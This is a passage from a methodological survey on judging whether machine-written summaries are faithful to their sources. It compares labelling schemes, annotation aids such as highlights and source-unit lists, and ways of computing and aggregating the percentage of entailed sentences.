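Annotators also need a rule for reported speech. Ding and colleagues treat a quotation or citation with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may state its content directly. If the statement's source is anonymous, they treat its content as uncertain, and a summary that omits the uncertainty is unsupported. They borrowed this rule from the conventions for reading academic papers, where a citation is a sign of care. The rule is less convincing for news, where a journalist may name a politician precisely because the claim is disputed.

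### Yes or no, or degrees of support

A yes/no label does not distinguish a sentence with one wrong detail from one that is wholly invented. Some evaluations add a middle category. In Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, assessors from NIST judged sentences from machine-written answers against a passage that the answer cited. They used three labels:

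- Full support, if the passage supports all of the information in the sentence.
- Partial support, if the passage supports some of the information but not the rest.
- No support, if the passage is irrelevant and supports no part of the sentence.

One cited passage covers college scholarships, racial integration and the business of sport, and mentions Jackie Robinson's entry into baseball. An answer sentence says that events like Robinson breaking racial barriers still resonate, and that inequality and representation remain critical concerns. That sentence received partial support, while another about how COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship received none.

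The organisers score a fully supported sentence as 1, a partially supported sentence as 0.5 and an unsupported sentence as 0. A four-sentence summary with two fully supported sentences, one partially supported and one unsupported therefore scores 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. A yes/no rule gives 50%. The weighted score uses more information, but it is harder to interpret because a sentence gets 0.5 whether one of its ten details is unsupported or nine are.

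The three definitions also leave gaps. None quite fits a passage that contradicts a sentence, because the passage is relevant to the sentence but supports no part of it, although an assessor would presumably choose "no support". The "partial support" label is designed for sentences with some parts missing from the source, so it is awkward to apply when a sentence makes a stronger claim than the source does. "The city closed the bridge and cancelled two bus routes" is a clear case of partial support, but "Repairs will take six weeks" is not, because the source supports a weaker version of the whole sentence rather than one part of it.

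A sentence should count toward the percentage entailed only if the source fully supports it. Partial-support labels can still be worth collecting, because they show whether a low score comes from wholly invented sentences or from sentences with one unsupported detail.

### The decision tree in VeriGray

VeriGray, the dataset Ding and colleagues built for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, treats hard cases most carefully. Its annotators follow a decision tree. They first ask whether the sentence contains a fact. If it does, they ask whether the document supports that fact, and if so, whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. If the document does not support it, they decide whether the document contradicts it, whether outside knowledge would supply the missing support, or whether neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it.

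The labels have formal definitions. Let *D* be the document, *E* knowledge of the outside world, and *s* the summary sentence. "⊨" means "implies", "⊭" means "does not imply", "¬*s*" means that *s* is false, and "*E* ∪ *D*" means outside knowledge and the document together.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| No-Fact | *s* states no fact |
| Explicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in *s* |
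| Implicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but *s* is not Explicitly-Supported |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* |
| Out-Dependent | *D* ⊭ *s*, but *E* ∪ *D* ⊨ *s* |
| Fabricated | *D* ⊭ *s*, *D* ⊭ ¬*s* and *E* ∪ *D* ⊭ *s* |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels |

In one example of implicit support, an article reports that Eugene won the right to host the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, and that Osaka was awarded the 2007 championships the same way. The summary says that this was "not the first time" a host had been chosen without bidding. The article never uses those words or an equivalent, but if the article is true, the summary's claim must be true too.

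For contradiction, the paper uses an article about an upcoming fight in which José Aldo will defend his belt for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. The summary says McGregor is the one making his eighth defence. An example of fabrication comes from a golf article in which Camilo Villegas scored two of the day's five holes-in-one, a total that equalled a record. The summary says Villegas tied the record with his two. This error would be easy to miss because the article mentions the holes-in-one, the record and the tie.

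Every label except Ambiguous is a branch of the tree. If a sentence has two plausible readings, the annotator goes through the tree once for each and labels the sentence Ambiguous if the results differ. For example, one summary says that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007." The source explicitly supports this sentence if "in 2007" dates the protests, but does not support it if the phrase dates the relocation. The annotators keep both verdicts instead of guessing which reading is correct.

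### What counts as outside knowledge

The definition of Out-Dependent separates knowledge of a language from knowledge of the world. Ding and colleagues leave vocabulary, grammar and the ordinary conventions of language out of *E* and treat them as part of every document. A summary can therefore replace "cross" with "use" without drawing on outside knowledge, but replacing a green jacket with a Masters title requires it. The boundary is less sharp than the notation makes it look, because to a golf fan "green jacket" may simply be another name for the title.

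The definitions also assume that the document never conflicts with outside knowledge. If an article gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, *E* ∪ *D* would contradict itself and so imply every sentence. Any sentence that the article alone did not imply would then count as Out-Dependent. The researchers removed documents that contradicted themselves, but real articles also contain factual errors, and for those an annotator has to treat the source as the standard.

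The scheme is in one respect stricter than NIST's definition of entailment, which allows readers to combine a text with background knowledge. Inferring "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris" requires knowing that Paris is in France. Read literally, the definitions therefore make the inferred sentence Out-Dependent, although hardly anyone would call it a hallucination. Researchers who use these labels have to state whether they count Out-Dependent sentences as faithful.

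Whether Out-Dependent sentences pass affects the result considerably. VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by several language models. About 74% of the sentences are faithful (61% with explicit support and 13% with implicit support). About 15% are unfaithful, mostly Fabricated (12%), another 9% are Out-Dependent, and under 1% are Ambiguous. Passing the Out-Dependent sentences therefore raises the pass rate from about 74% to about 83%. The shares also vary widely from one model to another.

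They should not be taken as typical of machine-written summaries, because the documents come from FaithBench. Bao and colleagues had ten models summarise each passage and kept only passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Bao and colleagues also note that some passages were designed to trick models into errors, for example by combining information about two people in the same profession. Ding and colleagues discarded some of this material and added summaries from newer models, but the remaining passages were still chosen for being difficult.

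Annotators probably label too few sentences Ambiguous. They have to notice a second reading to use the label, and people who have found one sensible reading of a sentence usually stop looking.

The other labels are better supported. The two annotators were graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI, and both had to pass a quiz on difficult cases. They searched the web for outside knowledge and had to cite a reliable page, such as a Wikipedia article, to label a sentence Out-Dependent. The annotation tool rejected submissions whose final label was inconsistent with the answers to the intermediate questions. A second annotator then reviewed each label, and the team rechecked a label if any of five language models gave a different one.

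### The generic hearer and the welcome hallucination

An older way to handle background knowledge is to imagine a standard reader. Under the AIS framework (Attributable to Identified Sources), which Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023, an annotator judges whether a "generic hearer" would find that the source supports a statement. This resembles NIST's "typical reader" and has the same weakness. Ding and colleagues object that annotators are particular people with different backgrounds and expertise, and that guidelines often don't specify how much common sense they may use. The framework gives an annotator no way to find out whether the generic hearer knows about green jackets.

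Bao and colleagues responded to the disagreement by adding two labels for the grey area. Their annotators mark individual stretches of a summary, using "unwanted" for clear and harmful hallucinations. A stretch is "benign" if it is clearly a hallucination but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome. It is "questionable" if it is not clearly a hallucination and people may disagree. The summary then takes the worst label of any stretch in it. From best to worst, the labels are consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted.

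Users often like it when a model adds a helpful fact, and the scheme reflects this. But its definition of "benign" mixes two separate questions, whether anything supports the content and whether readers are glad to have it. It also includes content that follows by logical reasoning, and if that reasoning starts from the source alone, the content is entailed and isn't a hallucination. "Questionable" is even harder to apply, because annotators must predict whether other people would disagree. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on both labels was low. Their annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 on the clear labels, but 0.58 when "questionable" became a third category and "benign" was merged with "consistent".

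Ding and colleagues relabelled four of these cases to show the advantage of their scheme, with mixed success. Their best example is the sentence about the 2014 Booker Prize, which all of the original annotators had marked consistent, presumably because they knew the year or did not think to check it. In the golf example, the claim about the record is wrong, but two of four annotators had called it "questionable" and one had called it "benign", vaguer labels that hid the error.

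Another of the four is less persuasive. The source says Turkey insists a Russian jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and the summary says the warnings were to leave Syrian airspace. All the original annotators marked this "unwanted". Ding and colleagues call it Ambiguous because it depends on what "its" refers to. On an ordinary reading, though, the airspace is Turkey's, and the sentence contradicts the source. Annotators should use Ambiguous only for readings that a sensible reader might adopt, because otherwise almost any error could qualify.

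VeriGray changes the evidence an annotator has to produce. The annotator looks for a web page that supplies the missing fact, and doesn't have to imagine a generic hearer or guess what readers would welcome. This makes the label easy for someone else to check. The method works less well when the missing step is an inference rather than a fact that anyone could look up.

### Inferences and interpretations

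Summaries often state a purpose, motive or significance that is not stated in the source. Tang and colleagues call these cognitive statements and judge them by three standards adapted from the law of circumstantial evidence. A statement is rational if it is reasonable to believe, even without direct evidence. It is grounded if it can be derived from the information in the source, and unequivocal if no other interpretation is reasonable. They label a statement Misleading if it is not rational, Speculative if it meets only the first standard, Reliable if it is both rational and grounded, and Unequivocal if it meets all three standards.

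The standard to apply depends on the use. Tang and colleagues suggest that a fictional character need only be rational, while an assistant should be grounded and a system that gives medical or legal judgments should be unequivocal. The "must" in the definition of entailment corresponds to the unequivocal standard. Many annotators will start to apply the grounded standard instead unless the guidelines forbid it, because a grounded statement feels supported.

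Some guidelines explicitly choose the more lenient standard. Min and colleagues tell annotators to accept paraphrases, omissions, changes in how specific a statement is, combinations of information from different parts of the source, and reasonable implications. Paraphrase and combination are uncontroversial, and omission usually is too. But accepting reasonable implications allows many sentences that an unequivocal standard would reject.

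Subbiah and colleagues studied machine-written summaries of stories by amateur authors and found four reasons why sensible people disagree about such sentences. The most common was vague or misleading wording, where the summary uses a word whose meaning only partly overlaps with the story's. In other cases, the summary assumes a minor detail or skips a step in a chain of causes. The rarest reason was that the summary makes explicit something the author only implied, as when it says that aliens abducted a character and the story mentions only "strange" figures. Most of the ambiguity therefore came from the summariser rather than the story.

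Rewriting sentences can remove much of the disagreement between annotators. The researchers asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rewrite unclear or unfaithful sentences to match the story. All three annotators gave the same label to 36% of the original sentences and 57% of the rewritten ones, and the share that a majority judged faithful rose from 20% to 89%. An annotator can use the same idea without changing the summary, by considering whether a small edit would make a doubtful sentence clearly entailed by the source. If so, the words that would have to change are the ones the source does not support.

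### Five sentences about the bridge

The table below applies two rules to five sentences that might appear in a summary of the bridge report. Under the strict rule, everything in the sentence must follow from the source units and be stated no more strongly than it is there. The lenient rule also accepts a conclusion that a reader would reasonably draw, and a forecast stated without its hedge if the sentence identifies the forecast's source and keeps the figures unchanged.

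| Summary sentence | Units | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Alder Street bridge was closed in March after cracks were found in its supports. | 1, 3, 4 | Entailed | Entailed |
| 2. Repairs will take six weeks and cost $2 million. | 6, 7 | Not entailed | Entailed |
| 3. About 12,000 vehicles use the bridge daily. | 5 | Entailed | Entailed |
| 4. Bus journeys will be ten minutes longer. | 8 | Not entailed | Not entailed |
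| 5. The city acted to protect drivers. | 3, 4, 5 | Not entailed | Entailed |

Two of the five sentences pass under the strict rule and four under the lenient one, so the same summary scores either 40% or 80%, even though no one has misread the source. The percentage of sentences entailed is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also publishes its rule.

Sentence 1 combines several units. Unit 1 gives the date, and unit 4 connects the closure to the cracks. The sentence omits the day of the month and the number of damaged supports, which only makes its claim weaker, and it keeps the source's "after". Sentence 3 changes "cross" to "use" and "each day" to "daily", and keeps "about". It also keeps the report's odd present tense, but an annotator should not penalise a summary for a flaw it shares with its source.

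Sentence 2 omits the engineer and replaces "expected" with "will". Ding and colleagues' rule on quotations allows the first change, because the source of the estimate is clear, but not the second, because "will" is more certain than "expected". "Repairs are expected to take six weeks and cost $2 million" would pass. An annotator could be more lenient on the grounds that readers know any statement about how long future repairs will take is a forecast. That is a reasonable description of how people read the news, but the same reasoning would excuse a summary that turned a tentative medical prognosis into a firm one.

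Sentence 4 has the same fault as sentence 2 and a worse one. It omits the word "some", so a passenger would take it to apply to every bus. It also adds the guess that the operator meant bus journeys. Someone might defend the sentence as a change in specificity under the guidelines of Min and colleagues, but that allowance would not exclude much if it covered a change from some cases to all.

Sentence 5 is the hardest to judge because the report does not give the city's reason for acting. By the standards of Tang and colleagues, the sentence is rational and probably grounded, but not unequivocal, since the city may have been thinking of pedestrians or trying to prevent more expensive damage. They treat a similar inference from their own data, "This policy helps prevent underage customers from accessing their products", as justified by its context. But that sentence describes what a policy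 does, while sentence 5 describes what a city intended, which is harder to establish. Under VeriGray's definitions, general knowledge about why cities close damaged bridges makes sentence 5 likely but does not imply it, so the label would be Fabricated, even though few readers of the report would dispute the sentence.

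## Does working from source units make the judgments better?

The verdicts on the bridge summary were all based on a list of eight source units. The report has only 54 words, so an annotator could have skipped the list and reread the report. Listing the units of a 600-word article might take an hour, and the list has to make the judging faster or more accurate to be worth that time. The evidence on this is indirect, because most of the relevant experiments gave annotators the full document with some passages highlighted. Highlights direct attention to the passages that matter, as a list does, but they leave the rest of the text in view.

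### What a list offers

The main attraction of a list of source units is that annotators reread less. If ten systems each write a five-sentence summary of one document, annotators have to find the evidence for 50 sentences. With a list, one person reads the document closely once and the other annotators work from the list. Annotators also judge all ten summaries against the same evidence. Without a list, they may find a supporting passage for one summary and miss it for another.

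Numbered units also give each verdict a visible reason, except when a sentence fails because nothing in the source supports it.

### When a unit is missing

If the annotator forgets unit 5, about traffic, none of the remaining seven units supports sentence 3 of the summary, "About 12,000 vehicles use the bridge daily". Anyone who relies on the list will mark that sentence "not entailed", so only sentence 1 passes the strict rule. The strict score falls from 40% to 20%, although neither the summary nor the report has changed. The lenient score falls from 80% to 60%, assuming the annotator still accepts sentence 5 without the traffic figure.

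*Controlled Text Reduction* (2022) reports a measured case of the same effect. The researchers wanted summarisers to express only the passages a user had highlighted. To check two systems, they extracted content units by hand from ten news documents and their summaries, then looked for a document unit that matched each summary unit. This is close to the method examined here, except that they scored summary units instead of sentences and did not pool the evidence.

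| System | Units supported by the full document | Units supported by the highlighted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the highlights | 85% | 52% |
| Trained without them | 81% | 30% |

The figures on the right measure how closely each system kept to the highlights and were not meant as faithfulness scores. Researchers who mistook a list of important units for a complete list would report these figures as faithfulness scores. They would also put the difference between the systems at 23 percentage points, when it is 4 points measured against the full document.

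Lists of facts written by language models are often incomplete. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four models split 2,168 clinical notes into facts. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged only one list in 20 complete. But they found that all of GPT-4o's facts were correct and 88% made sense on their own. Newer models may well leave out less. Omissions from an accurate list are still hard to catch, because a proofreader who reads only the list will find no errors in it.

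Munnangi and colleagues measure completeness by turning the entailment test around. They treat the list as the evidence and ask whether it entails each sentence of the source:

fact recall = source sentences entailed by the list ÷ all source sentences

GPT-4o's lists had recall of 78% to 89%, depending on the type of note, with GPT-4o as the judge. Some of the sentences that failed were only fragments, such as stray numbers. Recall was 85% to 92% when the score ignored fragments and gave more weight to sentences with more facts. Annotators can run the same test on their own lists. Without unit 5, the bridge list entails three of the report's four sentences, so its recall is 75%, and annotators can check the fourth sentence to find the missing unit.

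Omissions from the list of source facts do the most harm to summary sentences that combine several facts. If the list omits a random tenth of the facts, a faithful sentence that depends on one fact has a 10% chance of being judged unsupported, and a sentence that depends on three has a 27% chance. The real risk is probably lower, because summaries favour important facts, which annotators are less likely to overlook.

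### When a unit loses its context

A complete list can still mislead if its units no longer mean what they meant in the document. *Controlled Text Reduction* found that readers needed the surrounding text to connect the highlighted passages properly in 74% of document-summary pairs. Those passages were raw extracts, and a careful annotator would have replaced the pronouns and added missing names. *MaxIM* (2026), a method for training summarisers, also instructs a language model to replace pronouns when it lists claims.

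Automatic scorers do slightly worse when they check summaries against isolated source sentences. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, compared each summary sentence either with one source sentence at a time or with the whole document, up to a length limit. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries so that the more common kind does not dominate, was 76.4% with the whole document and 75.1% with single sentences. On one dataset, the whole document's advantage disappeared when they used correlations with human scores instead.

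Judging source units together should recover some of the support that is missed when each unit is judged alone. In *Where did you get that?* (Conroy et al., 2025), three analysts judged whether retrieved source sentences supported a summary sentence. Three separately chosen sentences seemed to provide better support than one sentence shown with its neighbours. The researchers had expected this because some summary sentences combine several source sentences.

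### Highlights for importance: HighRES

*HighRES* is an early test of whether marking up the source helps people evaluate summaries. Ten crowd workers read each of 50 BBC articles and highlighted up to 30 words they considered important. The researchers combined the highlights into a heat map, with darker colours where more workers had marked the text. Three judges then rated each summary from 1 to 100 on whether it contained all the important information and on whether it contained only important information. For comparison, the researchers collected three ratings per summary against the unmarked article.

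The workers who made the highlights agreed very little. Their Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.19. Their combined highlights covered 38% of the average article. The researchers attributed the low agreement to honest differences of opinion about what matters. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that a list of important units depends heavily on who writes it.

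For the ratings, the researchers reported the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A lower value means more agreement.

| Summaries | "Only important", highlights / none | "All important", highlights / none |
|---|---|---|
| TConvS2S | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.83 |
| PtGen | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.90 |
| Human reference | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.67 |

The researchers concluded that highlights improve agreement because they lowered the coefficient of variation in four of the six comparisons. That conclusion is shaky because highlights also raised the average ratings, and a higher mean lowers the coefficient even if the judges agree no more closely. For TConvS2S, the average "all important" rating rose from 41 to 50. Multiplying each mean by its coefficient gives a spread of about 34 points without highlights and 40 with them. By this rough calculation,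 the spread grew in five of the six comparisons.

HighRES also provides little evidence about faithfulness, because the judges rated importance and their ratings were not designed to detect invented content.

### Hints on long stories: LongEval

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting source passages affects faithfulness judgments, using science fiction stories of about 5,200 words. Annotators judged individual clauses, because the researchers had already found that scores vary less this way than when annotators rate whole summaries. The researchers altered 50 clauses in human-written summaries by swapping an entity or adding a negation, then adjusted the surrounding text so that each summary stayed internally consistent. Annotators judged these and 50 unaltered summaries in one of three conditions: with no highlights, with highlights chosen by a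 program called SuperPAL, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss's kappa | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 s | 115.6 s |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 s | 84.6 s |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 s | 60.4 s |

Overall, the highlights made almost no difference to accuracy, and agreement was slightly higher without them. SuperPAL's passages slowed annotators down, and even the hand-picked ones saved only a second per clause. But annotators caught most of the planted errors without highlights, so accuracy had little room to improve. Errors that a language model makes itself may be harder to spot than planted ones such as a swapped name.

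The last column is more encouraging, with hand-picked passages nearly halving the time annotators spent on the first five clauses of a summary. Krishna and colleagues think the passages help most early on because, after a few clauses, annotators know the story well enough to find the evidence themselves.

They also questioned five annotators who had used software-generated highlights while judging mostly machine-written summaries of stories and biomedical papers. Four said the highlights were sometimes useful, and the fifth said they were useful. Three said the highlights would not have been enough without reading the whole source, while two said they were sometimes enough for the stories. All five searched the source for keywords, though one did so only for the biomedical papers. One tried skimming the document but found it easier to read all of it first. Another complained that even relevant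 highlights could leave out a character's name.

The highlights helped most when a summary was mostly correct or copied its source nearly word for word. They helped least when a clause was wrong, because annotators then had to search the rest of the document before confidently rejecting the clause.

### Highlights for unfaithful sentences

Attribution is the task of finding the source passages that support a generated sentence. An unsupported sentence normally gets no passage at all, which leaves the annotator wondering whether the evidence is absent or the search failed. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, propose error-tolerant attribution, which also links unfaithful sentences to the most relevant part of the source. They sort the links for unfaithful sentences into four categories, with the following shares in a sample of summaries:

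- Contradiction (11%): the source says the opposite.
- Near match (36%): the source contains something similar, such as a climate initiative announced by the prime minister when the summary credits the mayor.
- Expected span (36%): the source has a passage where the information would belong, but the information is not there.
- None (17%): no part of the source is more relevant than any other.

Four research students then judged 76 summary sentences from 30 interviews and meetings, each sentence once with hand-made highlights and once without. No student judged the same document twice. Highlights cut the time per sentence by 30%, from 108 to 76 seconds, and balanced accuracy rose from 78% to 82%.

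This result probably overstates the method's benefit. When the people who made the highlights reached an unfaithful sentence, they saw an existing explanation of the error, which nobody would have when evaluating a new summary. In a smaller test with highlights from Gemini 2.0 Flash, two annotators worked 28% faster, but their accuracy dropped from 77% to 68%. They said that these highlights were less focused and often ran over several paragraphs.

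*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) had a similar problem when annotators read possible errors suggested by GPT-4 before judging a summary. They caught about 50 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, compared with 35 for annotators who labelled sentences unaided. But they also wrongly rejected about 15 of the 36 faithful ones, because GPT-4's false suggestions were often persuasive.

### Why the studies disagree

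Ernst and colleagues suggest that highlights did not help in LongEval because they were of poor quality. LongEval's annotators did complain about quality, but they were describing the highlights SuperPAL chose. The passages that the researchers chose by hand did not help overall either, so quality cannot be the whole explanation.

The number of judgments per document explains more. The students judged only two or three sentences from each document, so they were always in the early phase, when highlights also saved LongEval's annotators time. In that phase, LongEval's software highlights saved 27% of the time and its hand-picked highlights saved 48%. The corresponding savings in the later study were 28% and 30%. On this reading, the two studies' results are largely consistent, and highlights save time until the annotator knows the document.

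Two other experiments fit this pattern. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), crowd workers judged single sentences against news articles. Highlights generated by software cut the average time from 225 to 178 seconds and raised agreement (kappa) from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still poor. In *Traceable Text* (2024), patients and other lay readers answered questions about medical notes, with a new note for each question. When the summary contained a hallucination, they answered correctly 70% of the time with links between summary and source, and 12.5% without. They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. These readers were answering questions rather than checking every sentence, so the links may have helped simply by getting them to look at the source.

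This weakens the case for reusing a list. Suppose a list saves 32 seconds per sentence, as the hand-made highlights did for the students. If the list takes 40 to 60 minutes to write, annotators would recover that time after about 75 to 112 sentences, or 15 to 22 five-sentence summaries. A single annotator would know the article thoroughly long before then, so the list would save them much less time. The list is more useful when many annotators each judge a few summaries of the document.

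The arrangement of the source material also matters. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the links to evidence the same and changed only how the source documents were laid out on the screen. Two spatial layouts improved overall accuracy and reduced workload compared with a linear one. An unordered list of 100 units could therefore save less time than intended, and grouping the units by topic may help.

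Highlighting remains common despite the mixed evidence. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), annotators checked facts from summaries with the most similar 25% of source sentences highlighted. They reached a kappa of 0.63, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from this result whether the highlights helped.

### When to return to the full source

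In theory, an annotator with the right evidence doesn't need to return to the source. Ernst and colleagues call an attribution perfect if the rest of the document adds no information about whether the summary sentence is faithful. Real attributions fall short of this. An expert who checked the team's hand-made attributions found that they contained 91% of the relevant source sentences.

If nothing on the list supports a sentence, the annotator should therefore search the full source before marking it "not entailed". About half of the unfaithful sentences in the sample from Ernst and colleagues were of this kind (expected span or none). Keyword searches work well for names and numbers, but LongEval's annotators found them less helpful for emotions and for words with many synonyms. For those, the annotator has to reread the relevant part of the document, which is easier if they read it all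 at the start, as Krishna and colleagues recommend.

The annotator needs to do the same search when a unit nearly matches the summary sentence. If the sentence says that the mayor announced a climate initiative and the unit says that the prime minister did, another part of the document may still mention an announcement by the mayor. When a unit directly contradicts the sentence, the annotator usually only needs to reread the surrounding passage and check for a later correction.

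Some sentences that seem to pass are also worth rechecking, especially those that combine units from distant parts of the source. In *Controlled Text Reduction*, a third of the faithfulness errors came from highlighted passages that the system had joined incorrectly. Two units about "the minister" may refer to different ministers, and a judge cannot tell this from the list if the person who wrote it also confused them.

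If the search finds support, the annotator should add the missing unit and recheck any other summary sentences that failed because it was missing. In the bridge example, searching for "12,000" turns up the report's second sentence. The annotator restores unit 5, sentence 3 passes, and the strict score returns to 40%. Researchers can also report how many rejections these searches overturned, which gives readers some idea of how complete the unit lists were.

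## How is the percentage computed, and how certain is it?

Once every sentence has a label, the score for one summary is simple arithmetic:

percentage entailed = summary sentences entailed ÷ summary sentences judged × 100

This gives the bridge summary its 40% (2 ÷ 5) under the strict rule and 80% (4 ÷ 5) under the lenient one. Lee and colleagues use the same formula in UniSumEval, where the numerator is the number of sentences without a factual error. The formula gives every sentence equal weight, so a misspelt middle name can lower the score as much as a wrong cause of death. *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, also treats all factual errors as equally severe and acknowledges this as a limitation.

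### Averaging summaries or pooling sentences

A system's score has to combine many summaries. Let summary *i* have *n*ᵢ judged sentences, of which *e*ᵢ are entailed, and let there be *N* summaries. Researchers can average the summaries' scores or pool all the sentences:

average per summary = 100 × (*e*₁/*n*₁ + *e*₂/*n*₂ + … ) ÷ *N*

pooled percentage = 100 × (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … ) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … )

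Suppose a system writes one summary with 2 of 5 sentences entailed (40%) and another with 9 of 10 (90%). Averaging the two percentages gives 65%, but pooling the sentences gives 11 of 15, or 73.3%. The pooled figure is higher because the summary with the higher percentage is also longer. If all summaries have the same number of sentences, the two methods give the same result.

Pooling the sentences from all summaries lets unusually long summaries dominate the percentage. The summaries in UniSumEval average 133 words, but the longest has 2,349, so it could count as much as 17 average-length ones. Averaging the percentages of individual summaries has the opposite problem, because the only sentence in a one-sentence summary counts as much as all ten in a ten-sentence summary. People mostly read summaries one at a time, which is a reason to prefer the average when choosing a summariser. The pooled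 figure better measures how often a sentence is wrong. Researchers should report both when they differ noticeably.

### Which sentences count, and for how much

Several smaller decisions also change the result. The table applies some of them to the bridge summary under the strict rule.

| Change | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 ÷ 5 | 40% |
| Half credit for sentences 2 and 4 | 3 ÷ 5 | 60% |
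| An added opening line, "Here is a summary", counts as not entailed | 2 ÷ 6 | 33% |
| The same line counts as entailed | 3 ÷ 6 | 50% |
| The summariser splits sentence 1 into two entailed sentences | 3 ÷ 6 | 50% |

If partly supported sentences get half credit, as in the scheme of Upadhyay and colleagues, a system with a mistake in every sentence could score 50%, the same as a system that gets half its sentences entirely right and invents the rest. A yes/no score would distinguish them, giving the first system 0% and the second 50%.

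If annotators exclude the opening line because it states no fact, as Ding and colleagues do, the score stays at 40%. Under this rule, a summary with no factual sentences, such as a refusal, has no score because the denominator is zero. Researchers should leave such summaries out of the average and report how many there were, since a system that often refuses could otherwise look very reliable.

Upadhyay and colleagues show how much the denominator matters with a three-sentence answer. One sentence is fully supported, one is partially supported and one cites no source, for a total of 1.5 points. Dividing by the two sentences with citations gives a weighted precision of 75%, and dividing by all three gives a weighted recall of 50%. The organisers report both figures.

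Dropping doubtful sentences can raise a summariser's score as much as counting them as entailed. For one of their tests of automatic detectors, Ding and colleagues remove the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences as well as those without facts. In VeriGray, 74% of sentences are faithful and 15% are unfaithful, so if researchers scored summarisers this way, the score would be 74 ÷ 89, or 83%. Counting the Out-Dependent sentences as entailed also gives 83%.

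The last row of the table shows that punctuation can change the score even when the content is the same. Software that splits summaries into sentences can also change the score if it splits in the wrong place. *Averaging Bias* warns that automatic splitting can produce malformed fragments. Ding and colleagues had annotators correct the software's splits by hand where necessary.

### Combining the annotators' votes

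When several people judge each sentence, researchers need a rule for combining the votes into one label. Suppose each annotator gives the right label 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A perfectly faithful summary would score about 97% if a majority of three annotators decides, but 73% if all three must accept a sentence (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If a sentence fails only when all three reject it, the summary would score 99.9%, but 27% of unfaithful sentences would also pass. The 2020 study of XSum used a rule of this last kind.

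Majority voting treats both kinds of mistake alike, so it is a sensible default. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) kept annotation costs down by adding annotators only when the first ones disagreed. They did this for the first part of their data, which consists of answers to questions rather than summaries. Two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, a final two were added. For the rest of the data, the researchers removed the least reliable annotators and collected three labels per sentence.

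An even number of voters can tie. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) resolves ties by calling the text inconsistent with its source, although its voters are language models. Human annotators can also discuss their disagreements, as they did in a second round of annotation for FaithBench. Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep their judgments if they were confident, so that the discussion would not force agreement.

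### The fully entailed rate

A reader who relies on a summary may care more about whether it has any bad sentences than about the share of good ones. The fully entailed rate is the share of summaries in which every judged sentence is entailed. Each summary gets the lowest label among its sentences instead of their average. In an example from *Averaging Bias*, a three-sentence summary with one error scores 0.67 by averaging and 0 by this rule. The bridge summary fails under both the strict and the lenient rule because sentence 4 is not entailed under either.

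Researchers should calculate the percentage from the sentence labels, not from one verdict per summary, because people who judge a whole summary tend to forgive an isolated error.

The two measures can look very different. If each sentence passes independently with probability 0.94, the chance that all the sentences of a summary pass is 0.94 multiplied by itself once for each sentence:

- five sentences: 0.94⁵ = 0.73
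- ten sentences: 0.94¹⁰ = 0.54

A system that scores 94% would make at least one error in about a quarter of its five-sentence summaries and nearly half of its ten-sentence ones. For 94% of its five-sentence summaries to be error-free, it would need to get 98.8% of its sentences right.

The rate therefore depends heavily on length. *Averaging Bias* reports an average of 3.3 sentences per summary in one collection of news summaries and 8.5 in another benchmark, DiverSumm. At those lengths, the same 94% would mean that about 82% and 59% of summaries, respectively, contain no errors. This makes the fully entailed rate hard to compare between systems that write summaries of different lengths, although readers do encounter more errors in longer summaries. The rate's advantage is that a system cannot improve it by splitting a correct sentence in two.

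### Why sentences may not be independent

Sentences in the same summary share a source document, and some documents are harder to summarise than others. One error can also lead to another, for example when a summary confuses two people early on and then draws a conclusion from that mistake. The annotation may make labels within a summary even more dependent on each other, because a strict annotator who judges a whole summary lowers all its labels together, and one missing source unit can make several sentences fail.

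When failed sentences cluster, fewer summaries contain one. If 94% of sentences pass and every summary has five sentences, the average summary has 0.3 failed sentences. The share of summaries with no failed sentences can then range from 70%, if no summary has more than one, to 94%, if failures always fill a whole summary. If sentences fail independently, it is 73%.

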